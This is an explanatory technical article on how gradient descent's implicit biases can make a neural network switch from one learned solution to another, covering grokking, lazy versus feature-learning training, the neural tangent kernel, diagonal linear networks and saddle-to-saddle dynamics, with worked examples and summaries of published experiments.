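# How gradient descent's early and late implicit biases can replace one learned solution with another

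## What does it mean for a network to change its solution when nothing penalises the old one?

In machine learning, implicit bias is the tendency of a training algorithm to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well, even though no term in the training objective favours them. Interest in it grew because large neural networks have far more parameters (adjustable numbers, also called weights) than training examples, and training tends to find settings that work on new data even though most settings that fit the examples would not. A network can also fit its training data by one rule early in training and by another much later, although nothing in the objective penalises the first. One family of explanations attributes this change to gradient descent, the standard training procedure, whose implicit bias can differ between the early and late parts of a run.

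In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on half of all the division equations in arithmetic modulo 97 and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn its properties only from the equations containing it. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved for the first 100,000 steps and took close to a million to catch up. The team called this late jump grokking. Most of their experiments used weight decay, a penalty that pulls weights toward zero, but this run did not.

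Networks can also lose an ability during training. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers that first acquired in-context learning (answering from examples in the input) and then slowly lost it while the training loss kept falling. Again, the default set-up had no penalty. Each case is a solution switch, meaning that the rule a network uses to make predictions changes during one training run.

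### The terms

Write θ for all the parameters of a network and f(θ; x) for its output on input x. A loss L(θ) measures the average error on the training examples. Gradient descent lowers it by repeated small steps against the gradient:

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η∇L(θ_{t−1}),

where η is the step size. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, dθ/dt = −∇L(θ), and most of the theory concerns gradient flow because it is easier to analyse. In practice people estimate the gradient from random subsets of the data (minibatches), and often rescale the step for each parameter separately, as the optimizer Adam does. Power and colleagues used Adam with minibatches, so their run is not plain gradient descent.

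The square loss is (f − y)², where f is the network's output and y is the target. Cross-entropy, which is used for classification, is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The network outputs a score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. With two classes, labels y = ±1 and a single output f, cross-entropy reduces to the logistic loss, log(1 + e^{−yf}). Many proofs replace it with the exponential loss, e^{−yf}, which behaves the same way once yf is large. The square loss is zero when f = y, but cross-entropy is positive for all finite logits and approaches zero only as the correct logit gets further ahead of the others.

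The margin on an example is the correct class's score minus the highest other score (yf with two classes and one output), and the margin on a dataset is the smallest of these. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L for some fixed L. Networks with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, are homogeneous if they have no skip connections and no bias terms after the first hidden layer. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous classifier can increase its margin but leaves every predicted class unchanged, so its decisions depend only on the direction of the weight vector θ. Dividing the margin by ‖θ‖^L gives the normalized margin, which scaling does not change.

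A network interpolates its training data when its training error is zero. For a classifier, the error counts only wrong answers, so the network can interpolate while its loss is still well above zero.

An explicit regularizer is a penalty deliberately added to the loss or to the update. The usual example is weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) gives linear regression with more weights than examples as the simplest case of implicit bias. Infinitely many weight vectors fit the data exactly, and gradient flow ends at the one closest in Euclidean distance to its starting point. The loss contains no distance term, so this preference comes entirely from the path that gradient flow takes.

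### A network small enough to solve by hand

The diagonal linear network is the model

f(x) = Σ_k (u_k² − v_k²) x_k.

The network is linear in x, with effective weights w_k = u_k² − v_k², but not in its parameters u and v, so it trains differently from ordinary linear regression. Training starts from u_k = v_k = α, so the initial output is zero whatever the initialization scale α.

With two features and one training example, x = (2, 1) with target y = 2, every w on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits exactly, including (1, 0), (0, 2), (0.8, 0.4) and (5, −8). Infinitely many parameter settings also produce each of these predictors. For example, u₁ = 1, v₁ = 0 and u₁ = √2, v₁ = 1 both give w₁ = 1. The loss is zero at all of these solutions, so only the training algorithm can determine which one the network reaches.

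Gradient flow on the square loss gives du_k/dt = 4(y − f)x_k u_k, and the same equation with the opposite sign for v_k. The solution is u_k = αe^{x_k s/2} and v_k = αe^{−x_k s/2}, where s is a running total of the error over time (times a constant). Hence

w₁ = 2α² sinh(2s), w₂ = 2α² sinh(s).

Sinh is nearly a straight line near zero and grows exponentially further out. With α = 1, a small s is enough to fit the example, so both weights stay in the nearly straight range. Training ends at about (0.80, 0.39), close to (0.8, 0.4), the exact fit with the smallest Euclidean length, or L2 norm. With α = 0.01, training ends at about (0.995, 0.010), close to (1, 0), the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute values, or L1 norm.

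Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, proved the general version. Whenever gradient flow on this network reaches an exact fit, it is the fit that minimises

Q_α(w) = α² Σ_k q(w_k/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Q_α approaches the L2 preference (up to scale) as α grows and the L1 preference as α shrinks. If the true rule uses only r of d features, the L1 solution needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalise, while the L2 solution needs on the order of d.

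So far, the scale α has determined a single solution, and training stops there. If we instead give the same input (2, 1) the class label +1 and train with the exponential loss, the formulas for w₁ and w₂ still hold, except that s now accumulates the loss itself. The loss never reaches zero, so s grows without bound, and the ratio w₂/w₁ = 1/(2 cosh s) falls from one half toward zero. The direction of w therefore starts at (2, 1), which has the largest margin for a given L2 norm, and drifts toward (1, 0), which has the largest margin for a given L1 norm. A test input (−1, 3) has the score 3w₂ − w₁, which is positive at first and turns negative once w₂ is less than a third of w₁. The network's prediction on that input changes even though it classifies the training example correctly throughout and training includes no penalty.

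The flip comes when the training loss reaches exp(−7√5·α²). This is about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ for α = 1, which training can reach, but about 10⁻⁶¹ for α = 3. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, found the same dependence for diagonal networks on general separable data, with the early L2 behaviour breaking down when the loss is around exp(−α^D) for depth D, up to constants in the exponent. If α is large and the same training examples keep determining the margin, the network then passes through the intermediate Q solutions before reaching the L1 solution. In their simulations, some of the limiting behaviour appeared only at training losses well below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, so it may not appear in practice.

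### Three things people call fading

When an early solution "fades", its traces in the weights may be gone, or they may be intact but outweighed. The old rule may also still give the right answers on all the training inputs, so that the change is visible only on a suitably chosen test set. The two-feature network can show all three cases.

In the run without a penalty, w₂ = 2α² sinh(s) never stops growing, but w₁ grows faster. The early reliance on the second feature therefore remains in the weights, though its share of the output shrinks as w₁ outweighs w₂.

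A little weight decay changes the outcome. Each u_k now grows at the rate 2x_k e^{−f} − λ. The loss settles where this rate is zero for the first feature. The second feature has half the input value, so its rate there is −λ/2. As a result, u₂ decays exponentially, v₂ decays faster still, and w₂ goes to zero, which removes the second feature. The runs with and without weight decay look alike on the test input (−1, 3), so a change in test accuracy is not enough to tell whether a rule was removed or only outweighed. The difference probably matters in later training, because a rule that remains in the weights might return if further training weakens its competitor, whereas the network would have to relearn a deleted rule.

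The timing of a switch also depends on the test inputs. The input (−1, 3) changes class when w₂/w₁ falls below 1/3, (−1, 10) changes only at 1/10, and (1, 1) never changes. Predictions on a test set of inputs like (−1, 3) would change abruptly even though the weights drift smoothly, and predictions on inputs like (1, 1) would not change at all. Singh and colleagues faced this problem because both strategies available to their transformers solve every training sequence. They had to build special sequences, with labels reassigned at random, on which only in-context learning gives the right answer.

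### What a switch by bias alone requires

If nothing penalises the old solution, training must at least have no explicit regularizer, but much of the evidence on grokking comes from training that has one. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, compared training with and without weight decay. They trained a two-layer ReLU network on addition modulo 97 with cross-entropy and full-batch gradient descent (every step uses all the training data). With a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, the network fitted its training set within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped to 100% after about ten times as many. Without weight decay, the network still reached perfect test accuracy, but gradually and after vastly more training time, and they had to raise the learning rate as the loss fell to observe it. In that network, weight decay made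 the switch sharp but was not necessary for it.

Other influences remain after the penalty is removed. Minibatches add noise to the gradient, and Power and colleagues found that noise helped their networks generalise. Lyu and colleagues also describe a diagonal linear network that moves from a poor exact fit to a good one because of random noise in the labels, with no penalty on the weights. This is also an implicit bias, but it comes from the noise, so one needs full-batch training to isolate the bias of gradient descent itself.

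Gromov (2023) reports such a change in *Grokking modular arithmetic*. He trained a two-layer network with quadratic units on 49% of the modular arithmetic table, using full-batch gradient descent on the square loss with no regularizer. The network first overfitted, and its test loss rose to a peak right before its test accuracy jumped. During the jump, its weights took on a periodic structure that was absent while it was overfitting. Weight decay and adaptive optimizers generally made the jump happen earlier and let it happen with less data.

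Something must also keep the weights moving after the network classifies every training example correctly. Under cross-entropy, the gradient never vanishes at finite weights. Lyu and Li (2019) proved in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that once the training loss of a homogeneous network drops below a threshold, further training keeps increasing a smoothed version of the normalized margin. The weights grow without limit, so only their direction can settle, and it does so very slowly. Vardi notes that for a linear classifier, the distance to the maximum-margin direction generally shrinks like 1/log T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Under the square loss, the weights stop moving once the fit is exact. Gromov's network could still switch solutions because it classified the training examples correctly well before it fit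 them exactly, and its training loss was still slowly falling when the periodic weights formed.

Finally, the late bias has to favour a different solution from the early one. If the training input (2, 1) is replaced with (1, 1), the two effective weights stay equal, so the network never changes an answer, however long it trains. When the biases do favour different solutions, the data determine whether the later one is better. Lyu and colleagues trained diagonal linear networks on two classification problems, both with a small weight decay. In the first, the true rule used 3 of 100,000 features, and test accuracy rose to 100% late in training. In the second, the true rule separated the classes with a large L2 margin, and test accuracy started at 100% but later fell to nearly 50%, which is chance for two classes.

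## Why does a network first fit its data with almost fixed features, and what moves it on?

A network can fit its training examples with the features it started with and change those features only afterwards. To see how, expand the network to first order around its initial weights θ₀:

f(θ; x) ≈ f(θ₀; x) + ∇f(θ₀; x)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters. For a given input x, ∇f(θ₀; x) is a fixed list of numbers, one per parameter. The expansion treats these numbers as the features of x, and training only sets a coefficient for each. The result is linear in θ, though it can still be a nonlinear function of x because the features can depend on x in complicated ways.

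The neural tangent kernel (NTK) is the inner product of two inputs' feature vectors:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(θ₀; x)·∇f(θ₀; x′).

It gives the effect that a small gradient step on x′ has on the output at x. Write r_i = y_i − f(x_i) for the error left on training example i. Under gradient flow on the loss ½Σr_i², the output at any input x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = Σ_i K(x, x_i) r_i.

If the features barely change, K keeps its initial value and the network behaves as a kernel method, which predicts on a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. The training errors form a vector, and its component along each eigenvector of the matrix with entries K(x_i, x_j) shrinks like e^{−λt}, where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue. The network therefore quickly fits the patterns in the labels that lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, and can take extremely long to fit the rest.

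### Why a large output scale keeps the features fixed

Every smooth network follows its linear expansion for the first few steps. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) used the term lazy training for cases where this continues until training stops, and traced it to the scale of the output. Suppose the network is αh(θ), where h(θ₀) = 0 at the initial weights θ₀. To fit the targets y, the weights must satisfy α∇h·(θ − θ₀) ≈ y, so they move a distance proportional to 1/α. The relative change in the features shrinks at the same rate, so a network with a large α can fit its targets while its features barely change.

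Chizat and colleagues turned this into a condition by comparing how much one small gradient step changes the loss with how much it changes the features. For the square loss, training is lazy if

‖αh(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖∇²h(θ₀)‖ / (α‖∇h(θ₀)‖²) ≪ 1.

The second derivative ∇²h measures how quickly the features change as the weights move. They also proved that if h(θ₀) = 0, then over any fixed training time the weights move by at most order 1/α, and the network's outputs differ from those of its linear expansion by at most order 1/α.

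Large initial weights have the same effect, as long as the initial output stays near zero, because multiplying the weights of a homogeneous network of degree L by c multiplies its output scale by c^L. Width can also make a network lazy. If a two-layer network multiplies the sum of its m neurons' outputs by 1/√m, each neuron has to move less as m grows, and the network approaches the lazy regime. With a factor of 1/m, it does not approach this regime. In experiments on deep ReLU networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initializations are at the edge of the lazy regime.

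### The same transition in the diagonal network

The diagonal linear network f(x) = Σ(u_k² − v_k²)x_k makes it possible to follow this transition exactly. The gradient with respect to u_k is 2u_k x_k, and with respect to v_k it is −2v_k x_k. When all the weights equal α, the NTK is therefore 8α²⟨x, x′⟩, which is the ordinary inner product of the inputs multiplied by a constant. As with one training example, gradient flow on the square loss Σr_i² makes each weight grow or shrink in proportion to its own size, but now every example contributes. Write x_ik for feature k of example i, and let ν_i be eight times the error on example i accumulated over training time. Then u_k = α exp(½Σ_i ν_i x_ik) and v_k = α exp(−½Σ_i ν_i x_ik), and so

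w_k = 2α² sinh(Σ_i ν_i x_ik).

The sum inside the sinh is, up to a constant factor, the loss gradient for w_k accumulated over the whole run. The formula shows where the L2 and L1 preferences come from.

If α is large, the argument of sinh is tiny for any w_k of ordinary size. Since sinh z ≈ z for small z, w_k ≈ 2α² Σ_i ν_i x_ik, so w is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Any other exact fit differs from this one by a vector at right angles to every training input, so its L2 norm is larger. The network therefore ends at the exact fit with the smallest L2 norm.

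The small-α case is easier to see after inverting the formula, which gives Σ_i ν_i x_ik = arcsinh(w_k/2α²). For a weight much larger in magnitude than α², the right side is about ±log(|w_k|/α²). As α goes to zero, dividing this by log(1/α²) gives a value that approaches +1 or −1, matching the sign of w_k. For weights that go to zero, the value stays between −1 and 1. These are exactly the conditions that pick out the fit with the smallest L1 norm.

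The approach to ±1 is slow, though. At α = 0.01, log(1/α²) is only 9.2, so a weight of 0.1 gives 0.75 instead of 1. Woodworth and colleagues proved that a polynomially large α is enough to guarantee a nearly minimal L2 norm, but their guarantee for the L1 norm needs an exponentially small α, and some problems require an α that small. Diagonal networks of depth three or more need only a polynomially small α.

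The formula also shows what happens to the features. During training the kernel is

K(x, x′) = 8α² Σ_k cosh(Σ_i ν_i x_ik) x_k x′_k,

so each input feature gains weight in the kernel as accumulated error builds up on it. Take again the single example x = (2, 1) with target 2. With α = 10, u₁ goes from 10 to 10.02, and the kernel changes by less than a thousandth of one percent. With α = 0.01, u₁ grows a hundredfold to about 1, and the final kernel weights the first feature about a hundred times as heavily as the second.

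In each of these runs, the network reaches one exact fit and stops. To switch solutions, a network must first reach the lazy fit and then train long enough to leave it.

### A network that fits first and learns features later

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that this is what happens when a network groks. They tested the idea on a network simple enough to analyse:

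f(x) = (α/N) Σ_i φ(w_i·x), φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h².

The network is a committee machine, meaning that the outputs of its N hidden neurons all count equally, and only the vectors w_i are trained. Each input has D independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1/D. The target is y = ½(β*·x)², a quadratic function of the input along a single direction β*. Training uses plain gradient descent on the square loss with no weight decay.

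The output depends on the neurons only through their average w̄ and the average M of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ:

f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

In a wide network at initialization, w̄ = 0, M is the identity matrix, and the kernel is x·x′ + ε²(x·x′)². This kernel strongly favours linear functions, and its eigenvalue for them is 1/D. Kumar and colleagues give an eigenvalue of 2ε/D² for quadratic functions such as the target, and estimate from it that a lazy network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to learn the target. In their appendix they derive 2ε²/D² instead, which matches the ε² in the kernel, so the estimate should probably be D²/(2ε²). The two versions are the same at ε = 1. If D is also 100, the quadratic eigenvalue is one-fiftieth of the linear one, and the lazy network needs about 5,000 examples.

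A network that can change its features needs far fewer examples, on the order of D, because M can line up with β*. So between roughly D and D² examples, the initial features are not good enough, but the network can learn better ones. The experiments support this. The network never generalised with 50 training examples. With 120, the test loss fell much later than the training loss, and with 500 there was no such delay.

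Kumar and colleagues also split the test loss into three parts, which measure whether the weights have the right overall size, whether M lines up with β*, and how much of the output is linear in x. The target has no linear part, so any linear output on new inputs is error. In the run that grokked, the linear part rose first as the network used its strongest initial features to fit the training points, and the test loss rose with it. After 1,000 to 2,000 epochs (passes through the training data), M began to line up with β* and the linear part fell.

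Two settings, α and ε, controlled the delay. The delay grew continuously with α and disappeared when α was small enough. In the limit of very large α, the network never left its initial kernel, so its final test loss was poor. The setting ε determines how well the initial kernel suits the target. When ε was large, the test loss fell almost immediately. A small ε lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, apparently because the initial features were poor and feature learning had more to improve.

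For tasks with no ε to adjust, Kumar and colleagues measured the match between kernel and labels by

yᵀK₀y / (‖K₀‖‖y‖²),

where y is the list of labels and K₀ is the initial kernel matrix. This kernel-task alignment is high when the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. To vary it directly, they kept random Gaussian inputs and used eigenvectors of the initial kernel matrix as labels. With the top eigenvector as the labels, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalised. They also added a small amount of the final weights to the initial ones, and even a little removed the early rise in test loss. Because they could produce or remove the delay by changing the labels alone, without touching α, the delay is not just an artefact of an odd output scale.

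The committee machine grokked while the norm of its weights increased, with no penalty on them. This is a counterexample to earlier explanations, which attributed grokking to weight decay on the grounds that the solution that generalises needs smaller weights than the one that memorises. They could still hold where there is a penalty, and Lyu and colleagues proved a version of the switch in which a small weight decay ends the lazy phase.

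### Which of the other tests had no penalty

Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment on more familiar tasks, but only one of these tests shows what gradient descent does without a weight penalty. They trained a two-layer network with 100 hidden neurons on addition modulo 23, using 90% of the table, the square loss and plain gradient descent with no weight decay. Training accuracy was perfect after about 2,000 epochs, and the test loss caught up at around 3,000 to 4,000. The weight norm rose here too, and lowering α shortened the delay until it vanished. This delay is much smaller than the thousandfold one in the run by Power and colleagues, and 90% is a large share of the table.

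On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they used an earlier study's set-up in which large initial weights produce grokking. Lowering α to 0.0001, with the initial weights unchanged, removed the delay. They do not state whether these runs used weight decay, and the earlier study's explanation relied on it, so it is hard to treat this test as evidence either way.

The transformer test did use weight decay. It trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition with cross-entropy and AdamW, a version of Adam that shrinks the weights at every step. The delay disappeared at α = 0.15. Weight decay and α also had opposite effects on the delay. With α = 0.5 and a weight decay of 1 the delay was long, a decay of 5 removed it, and raising α to 1.4 at that decay brought it back. This fits the theory, since weight decay changes the kernel steadily and a network under strong decay cannot remain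 lazy for long. But the transformer still grokked even though its loss soon diverged from that of its linear expansion. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalisation.

They also tested a network trained with AdamW to imitate another network, and the apparent grokking came from the scoring method. An answer counted as correct if it came within a chosen distance of the target, and some distances made accuracy jump late even though the training and test losses fell together throughout.

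### What moves the network on

Under the square loss, gradient flow changes the weights at the rate Σ_i r_i ∇f(x_i), where r_i is the error on training example i. Once every r_i is zero, the weights stop changing, even if the network predicts badly on new inputs. Chizat and colleagues proved that if an over-parameterized network's initial features can fit any labels on the training set and the output scale α is large enough, the errors shrink exponentially and the weights stay within about 1/α of their starting point throughout training. Such a network ends at the kernel solution and never groks.

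To leave the lazy solution under square loss, then, a network must still have training error while its features change. Poor alignment supplies that error. The part of the labels along an eigenvector with a small eigenvalue λ takes a time of about 1/λ to fit, so much of it remains after the easy part is done. Fitting it with fixed features also requires a large movement of the weights. The shortest movement that fits the labels y has squared length

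‖θ − θ₀‖² = yᵀK⁻¹y = Σ_j (y·e_j)²/λ_j,

where e_j are the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and λ_j their eigenvalues. As Kumar and colleagues point out, a first-order expansion around θ₀ cannot be trusted if the weights have to travel that far. Multiplying the output by α multiplies K by α² and divides the squared distance by α². A larger α and better-aligned labels thus both help a network to stay lazy, though better alignment also means that the lazy solution generalises.

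The committee machine shows how the leftover error changes the features. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by α², which keeps the speed of the early fit the same for all α. With that choice, the weights of neuron i follow

dw_i/dt ∝ (1/α) Σ_j r_j (x_j + ε x_j x_jᵀ w_i).

The term r_j x_j pushes all the neurons in the same direction. It produces the linear part of the output, which is large from the start because α multiplies it. The other term multiplies w_i by the matrix Σ_j r_j x_j x_jᵀ, so it stretches the weights in proportion to their current size. With plenty of data and nothing fitted yet, it stretches them three times as strongly along β* as in any other direction. As long as the errors still contain the quadratic target, this stretching compounds and the neurons turn toward β*. The rate of stretching scales as 1/α, while the speed of the lazy fit does not depend on α.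 Raising α therefore delays the alignment, and if α is large enough, the network fits the data before the neurons have turned.

The training loss itself makes the early solution fade here. Once the quadratic part of the output carries the target, and provided there are more examples than input dimensions, any remaining linear part is an error on the training set, and gradient descent removes it. The linear part therefore goes to zero in the weights and is not just outweighed. The early solution also fits the training data less closely than the late one. In the modular addition network, training accuracy was perfect when the training loss was still about 0.06, and the loss kept falling toward zero while the network generalised. Training accuracy alone gives no reason for the change because both solutions are perfect by that measure, but the network was still reducing its loss, as Gromov's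 was.

A network needs leftover error to leave the lazy solution, but leftover error is not always enough. If the network has too few parameters to fit everything, the errors can settle at values for which the contributions r_i ∇f(x_i) cancel. Chizat and colleagues proved that for large α such a network converges to a local minimum of the loss, although there may be better solutions further away. They tested this by training a two-layer network of 50 neurons to match a network of three neurons on 100-dimensional inputs, with fresh data in each minibatch so that it could not memorise. With small initial weights the network learned the target well, and with large ones it got stuck at a high loss. With intermediate weights, the loss was still slowly falling when they stopped the run. A late escape from the lazy solution would occur in this intermediate range, and a run that ends too early would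 miss it.

How much error a lazy fit leaves in practice depends on the network, and for image classifiers it can be very large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Chizat and colleagues compared standard convolutional networks with versions they forced to be lazy by setting α to 10⁷. The lazy versions performed badly even on the training set:

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
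| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Wide VGG-11, lazy | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet, lazy | 55.0% | 56.7% |

These networks have enough parameters to fit the training set even with fixed features, but many of the kernel's eigenvalues are so small that training ends before it fits the corresponding parts of the labels. If α is moderate, the remaining training error is plenty to drive feature learning. The standard networks probably never reach a lazy solution that fits the training set, because they leave the lazy regime well before then.

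Under cross-entropy, the error never reaches zero, so even a network that starts very lazy eventually stops being well approximated by its linear expansion. How long that takes depends on how the margin and the logits grow.

### How far the features have to move, and how long the start matters

Initial weights, width, output scale and target size all affect laziness, and *Position* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines them in one number. It considers a two-layer linear network with one input and p hidden units, f(x) = θx, trained to match the target Sx. The network's effective weight is θ = Σ_i a_i b_i/Z, where Z is a normalising constant and each a_i and b_i starts at random as +1 or −1. The quantity Σ₀ = Σ_i (a_i² + b_i²)/2Z measures the size of the initial weights.

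Some products a_i b_i start with the same sign as S and grow during training, while the others shrink. Let G be the difference between the two groups' contributions to θ. It starts at Σ₀, and the NTK is proportional to it. Under gradient flow, G² − θ² stays constant. If θ starts at zero and ends at S, the kernel must therefore grow by the factor

√(1 + (S/Σ₀)²).

If the ratio Σ₀/S is 10, the kernel changes by half a percent and training is lazy, but if it is 0.1, the kernel grows tenfold. Making the network wider with Z = √p raises Σ₀, and shrinking the targets lowers S, so both raise the ratio and make training lazier. The diagonal network has the same structure, with 2α² in place of Σ₀ and w_k in place of S.

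Nam and colleagues conclude that grokking is a special case of bad initialization and that lowering the ratio from the start would remove the delay. Their evidence comes from Kumar and colleagues' MNIST and transformer runs, so it is not an independent test. The toy network also stops changing once it reaches zero loss, so it can show how much the features change on the way to a fit, but not a later switch to another solution.

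The ratio describes only the start of training. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* that the speed of feature learning later in training depends on the learning rate relative to the size of the weights. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, so in many networks multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the output approximately unchanged. When the output is exactly unchanged, a gradient descent step with learning rate η on weights of norm ‖θ‖ has the same effect as a step with learning rate η/‖θ‖² on weights of norm 1. For Adam and similar optimizers, the effective rate is η/‖θ‖. Growing weights can therefore slow feature learning even if the nominal learning rate is constant.

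They tested this on a small transformer trained on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. Nearly all of their networks fitted the training set almost immediately, typically within a thousand steps. Raising the effective learning rate could then induce grokking at any chosen point in training, and the rates that did so also made the features change faster. Their method explicitly rescales each layer's weights to their initial norm after the updates, so the result supports the link between feature change and generalisation but does not show that gradient descent alone would produce either.

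Without something to push it away, a network may stay near its early solution for a very long time. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-9 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 from initial weights of different sizes and measured how much the size affected final test accuracy. With minibatch gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.001, batches of 128 and no weight decay, every network exceeded 99.5% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 85.0% from the smallest initial weights and 58.6% from the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 left the gap essentially unchanged.

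This is what we would expect if the networks fit their data lazily and then had almost no error left to drive further change. But the experiment measured final accuracy, not feature change, so other explanations are possible. For example, the networks use batch normalization, so large initial weights also give them a small effective learning rate.

For gradient flow, a conserved quantity explains why the start can matter indefinitely. In the smallest two-layer network, f(x) = abx, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. The diagonal network has a similar constant: multiplying the formulas for u_k and v_k gives u_k v_k = α² at all times, so the initial scale can be read off the weights however long training lasts. Weight decay of strength λ makes this quantity shrink like e^{−2λt}. The noise and finite step size of minibatch training also erode it, but only slowly when the learning rate η is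 small. Das and colleagues estimate how far each effect has progressed after K steps with batches of size b:

- minibatch noise and finite steps: η²K/b
- weight decay: ληK
- the rescaled steps of Adam and similar optimizers: ηK

In the 5,000-epoch run, the first quantity was only about 0.012. A learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 16 raised it to about 4.7, and the gap in test accuracy fell from 22.8 to 9.7 points, still without weight decay. Adding a weight decay of 0.01 at that learning rate reduced the gap to 0.3 points. The formulas come from linear networks, and Das and colleagues use them to organise their results, not as a theorem about ResNets.

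Adam without weight decay reduced the gap to 4.3 points, while minibatch gradient descent with the same learning rate and batch size left it at about 26. So erasing the influence of the starting weights does not require a penalty, but slow gradient descent alone did not erase it in these experiments.

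## Which solutions does a network started from very small weights pass through?

A network with large starting weights can fit its training data before its features change much. With very small starting weights, the training loss stays flat for a while, then drops, and often repeats this pattern several times. On each plateau, the network's solution fits only part of the data. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics because each plateau lies near a saddle point of the loss, where the gradient is zero but some directions still lead downhill.

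### Why training begins at a saddle

Take a network with two weights, f(x) = uvx, and let the correct output be sx for some s > 0. If the inputs have variance 1, the average loss is ½(s − uv)², and gradient flow gives

du/dt = (s − uv)v, dv/dt = (s − uv)u.

Both rates are zero at u = v = 0, although the loss there is ½s², above its minimum of zero. Moving away along u = v lowers the loss and moving away along u = −v raises it, so the origin is a saddle. Near the origin, uv is negligible and the equations reduce to du/dt = sv and dv/dt = su. The sum u + v then grows like e^{st}, while the difference u − v shrinks like e^{−st}. A network that starts near the origin therefore stays there for a long time, and its weights grow faster when the pattern in the data is stronger.

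Deeper networks take much longer to leave the origin. If the output is the product of L equal weights u, each weight grows at the rate su^{L−1} near the origin, which is very slow when u is small and L > 2. Jacot, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks*, found that when the starting weights are proportional to α, the time to leave the origin is of order log(1/α) for two layers and α^{−(L−2)} for more. With s = 1 and α = 0.001, that is about 7 time units for two layers and 1,000 for three.

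### Two patterns, learned one after the other

A two-layer linear network with several inputs and outputs computes f(x) = W₂W₁x. If the inputs are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, the singular value decomposition of the input-output correlation matrix separates the task into independent modes. Each mode links one combination of inputs to one combination of outputs, and its singular value s measures its strength.

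Suppose also that the starting weights line up with the modes and are balanced, meaning that the two layers have equal weights u = v on each mode. Let a = uv be the amount of a mode that the network has learned. From the two equations above, da/dt = (s − a)(u² + v²), and since u² = v² = a,

da/dt = 2a(s − a), so a(t) = s/(1 + (s/a₀ − 1)e^{−2st}).

A mode of strength s and initial size a₀ reaches half its final size at about t = (1/2s) ln(s/a₀). With a₀ = 10⁻⁶, this takes 1.9 time units for a mode of strength 4 and 6.9 for a mode of strength 1. At time 4, the strong mode has reached 4.00 and the weak one is still at 0.003. The loss has fallen from 8.5 to about 0.5 and is almost flat. On this plateau, the network's output depends on a single combination of the inputs.

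Jacot and colleagues trace this stepwise learning to work by Andrew Saxe and others, which relied on carefully chosen starting weights. Random weights give a similar result if they are small enough. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) approximates the dynamics near the origin for random starting weights of size ε. When the weights along the strongest mode, with strength s₁, reach ordinary size, those along the next mode, with strength s₂, are still of order ε^{1−s₂/s₁}. For strengths 4 and 1 and ε = 0.001, this is about 0.006, close to the 0.007 from the balanced calculation.

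The plateau depends on the starting size and the data. With a₀ = 0.1, the weak mode is already at 0.22 when the strong one is half learned, so the two drops in the loss merge. If the two modes have equal strength, the network learns them together however small a₀ is. In simulations of linear networks by Zhang and colleagues, giving all modes the same strength removed every plateau except the initial one.

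### The ranks of the solutions

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it contains, so the plateau solution above has rank one and the final solution has rank two. Jacot and colleagues proved that, as the starting weights of a deep linear network shrink to zero, gradient flow leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as if each hidden layer had only one neuron, then approaches a saddle at which every weight matrix has rank one. The theorem assumes that one mode is strictly the strongest. It holds with probability 1 for up to three layers and with probability at least one half for deeper networks, for which they could not rule out that training gets stuck.

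They conjecture that training then visits saddles of higher and higher rank until it can fit the data. A proof would need to show that training does not approach the rank-one saddle from a direction that might change how it escapes. In deep networks, the loss also has a different shape around this saddle than around the origin, so the argument for the first escape does not carry over. When a four-layer network of width 100 was trained to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3, its loss showed three plateaus, as the conjecture predicts.

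### Whether a later stage keeps the earlier solution

In the two-mode calculation, uncorrelated inputs make the modes independent, so the strong mode stays at 4 while the weak one grows, and the later stage only adds to the earlier solution. With correlated inputs, a later stage can replace what the network learned earlier.

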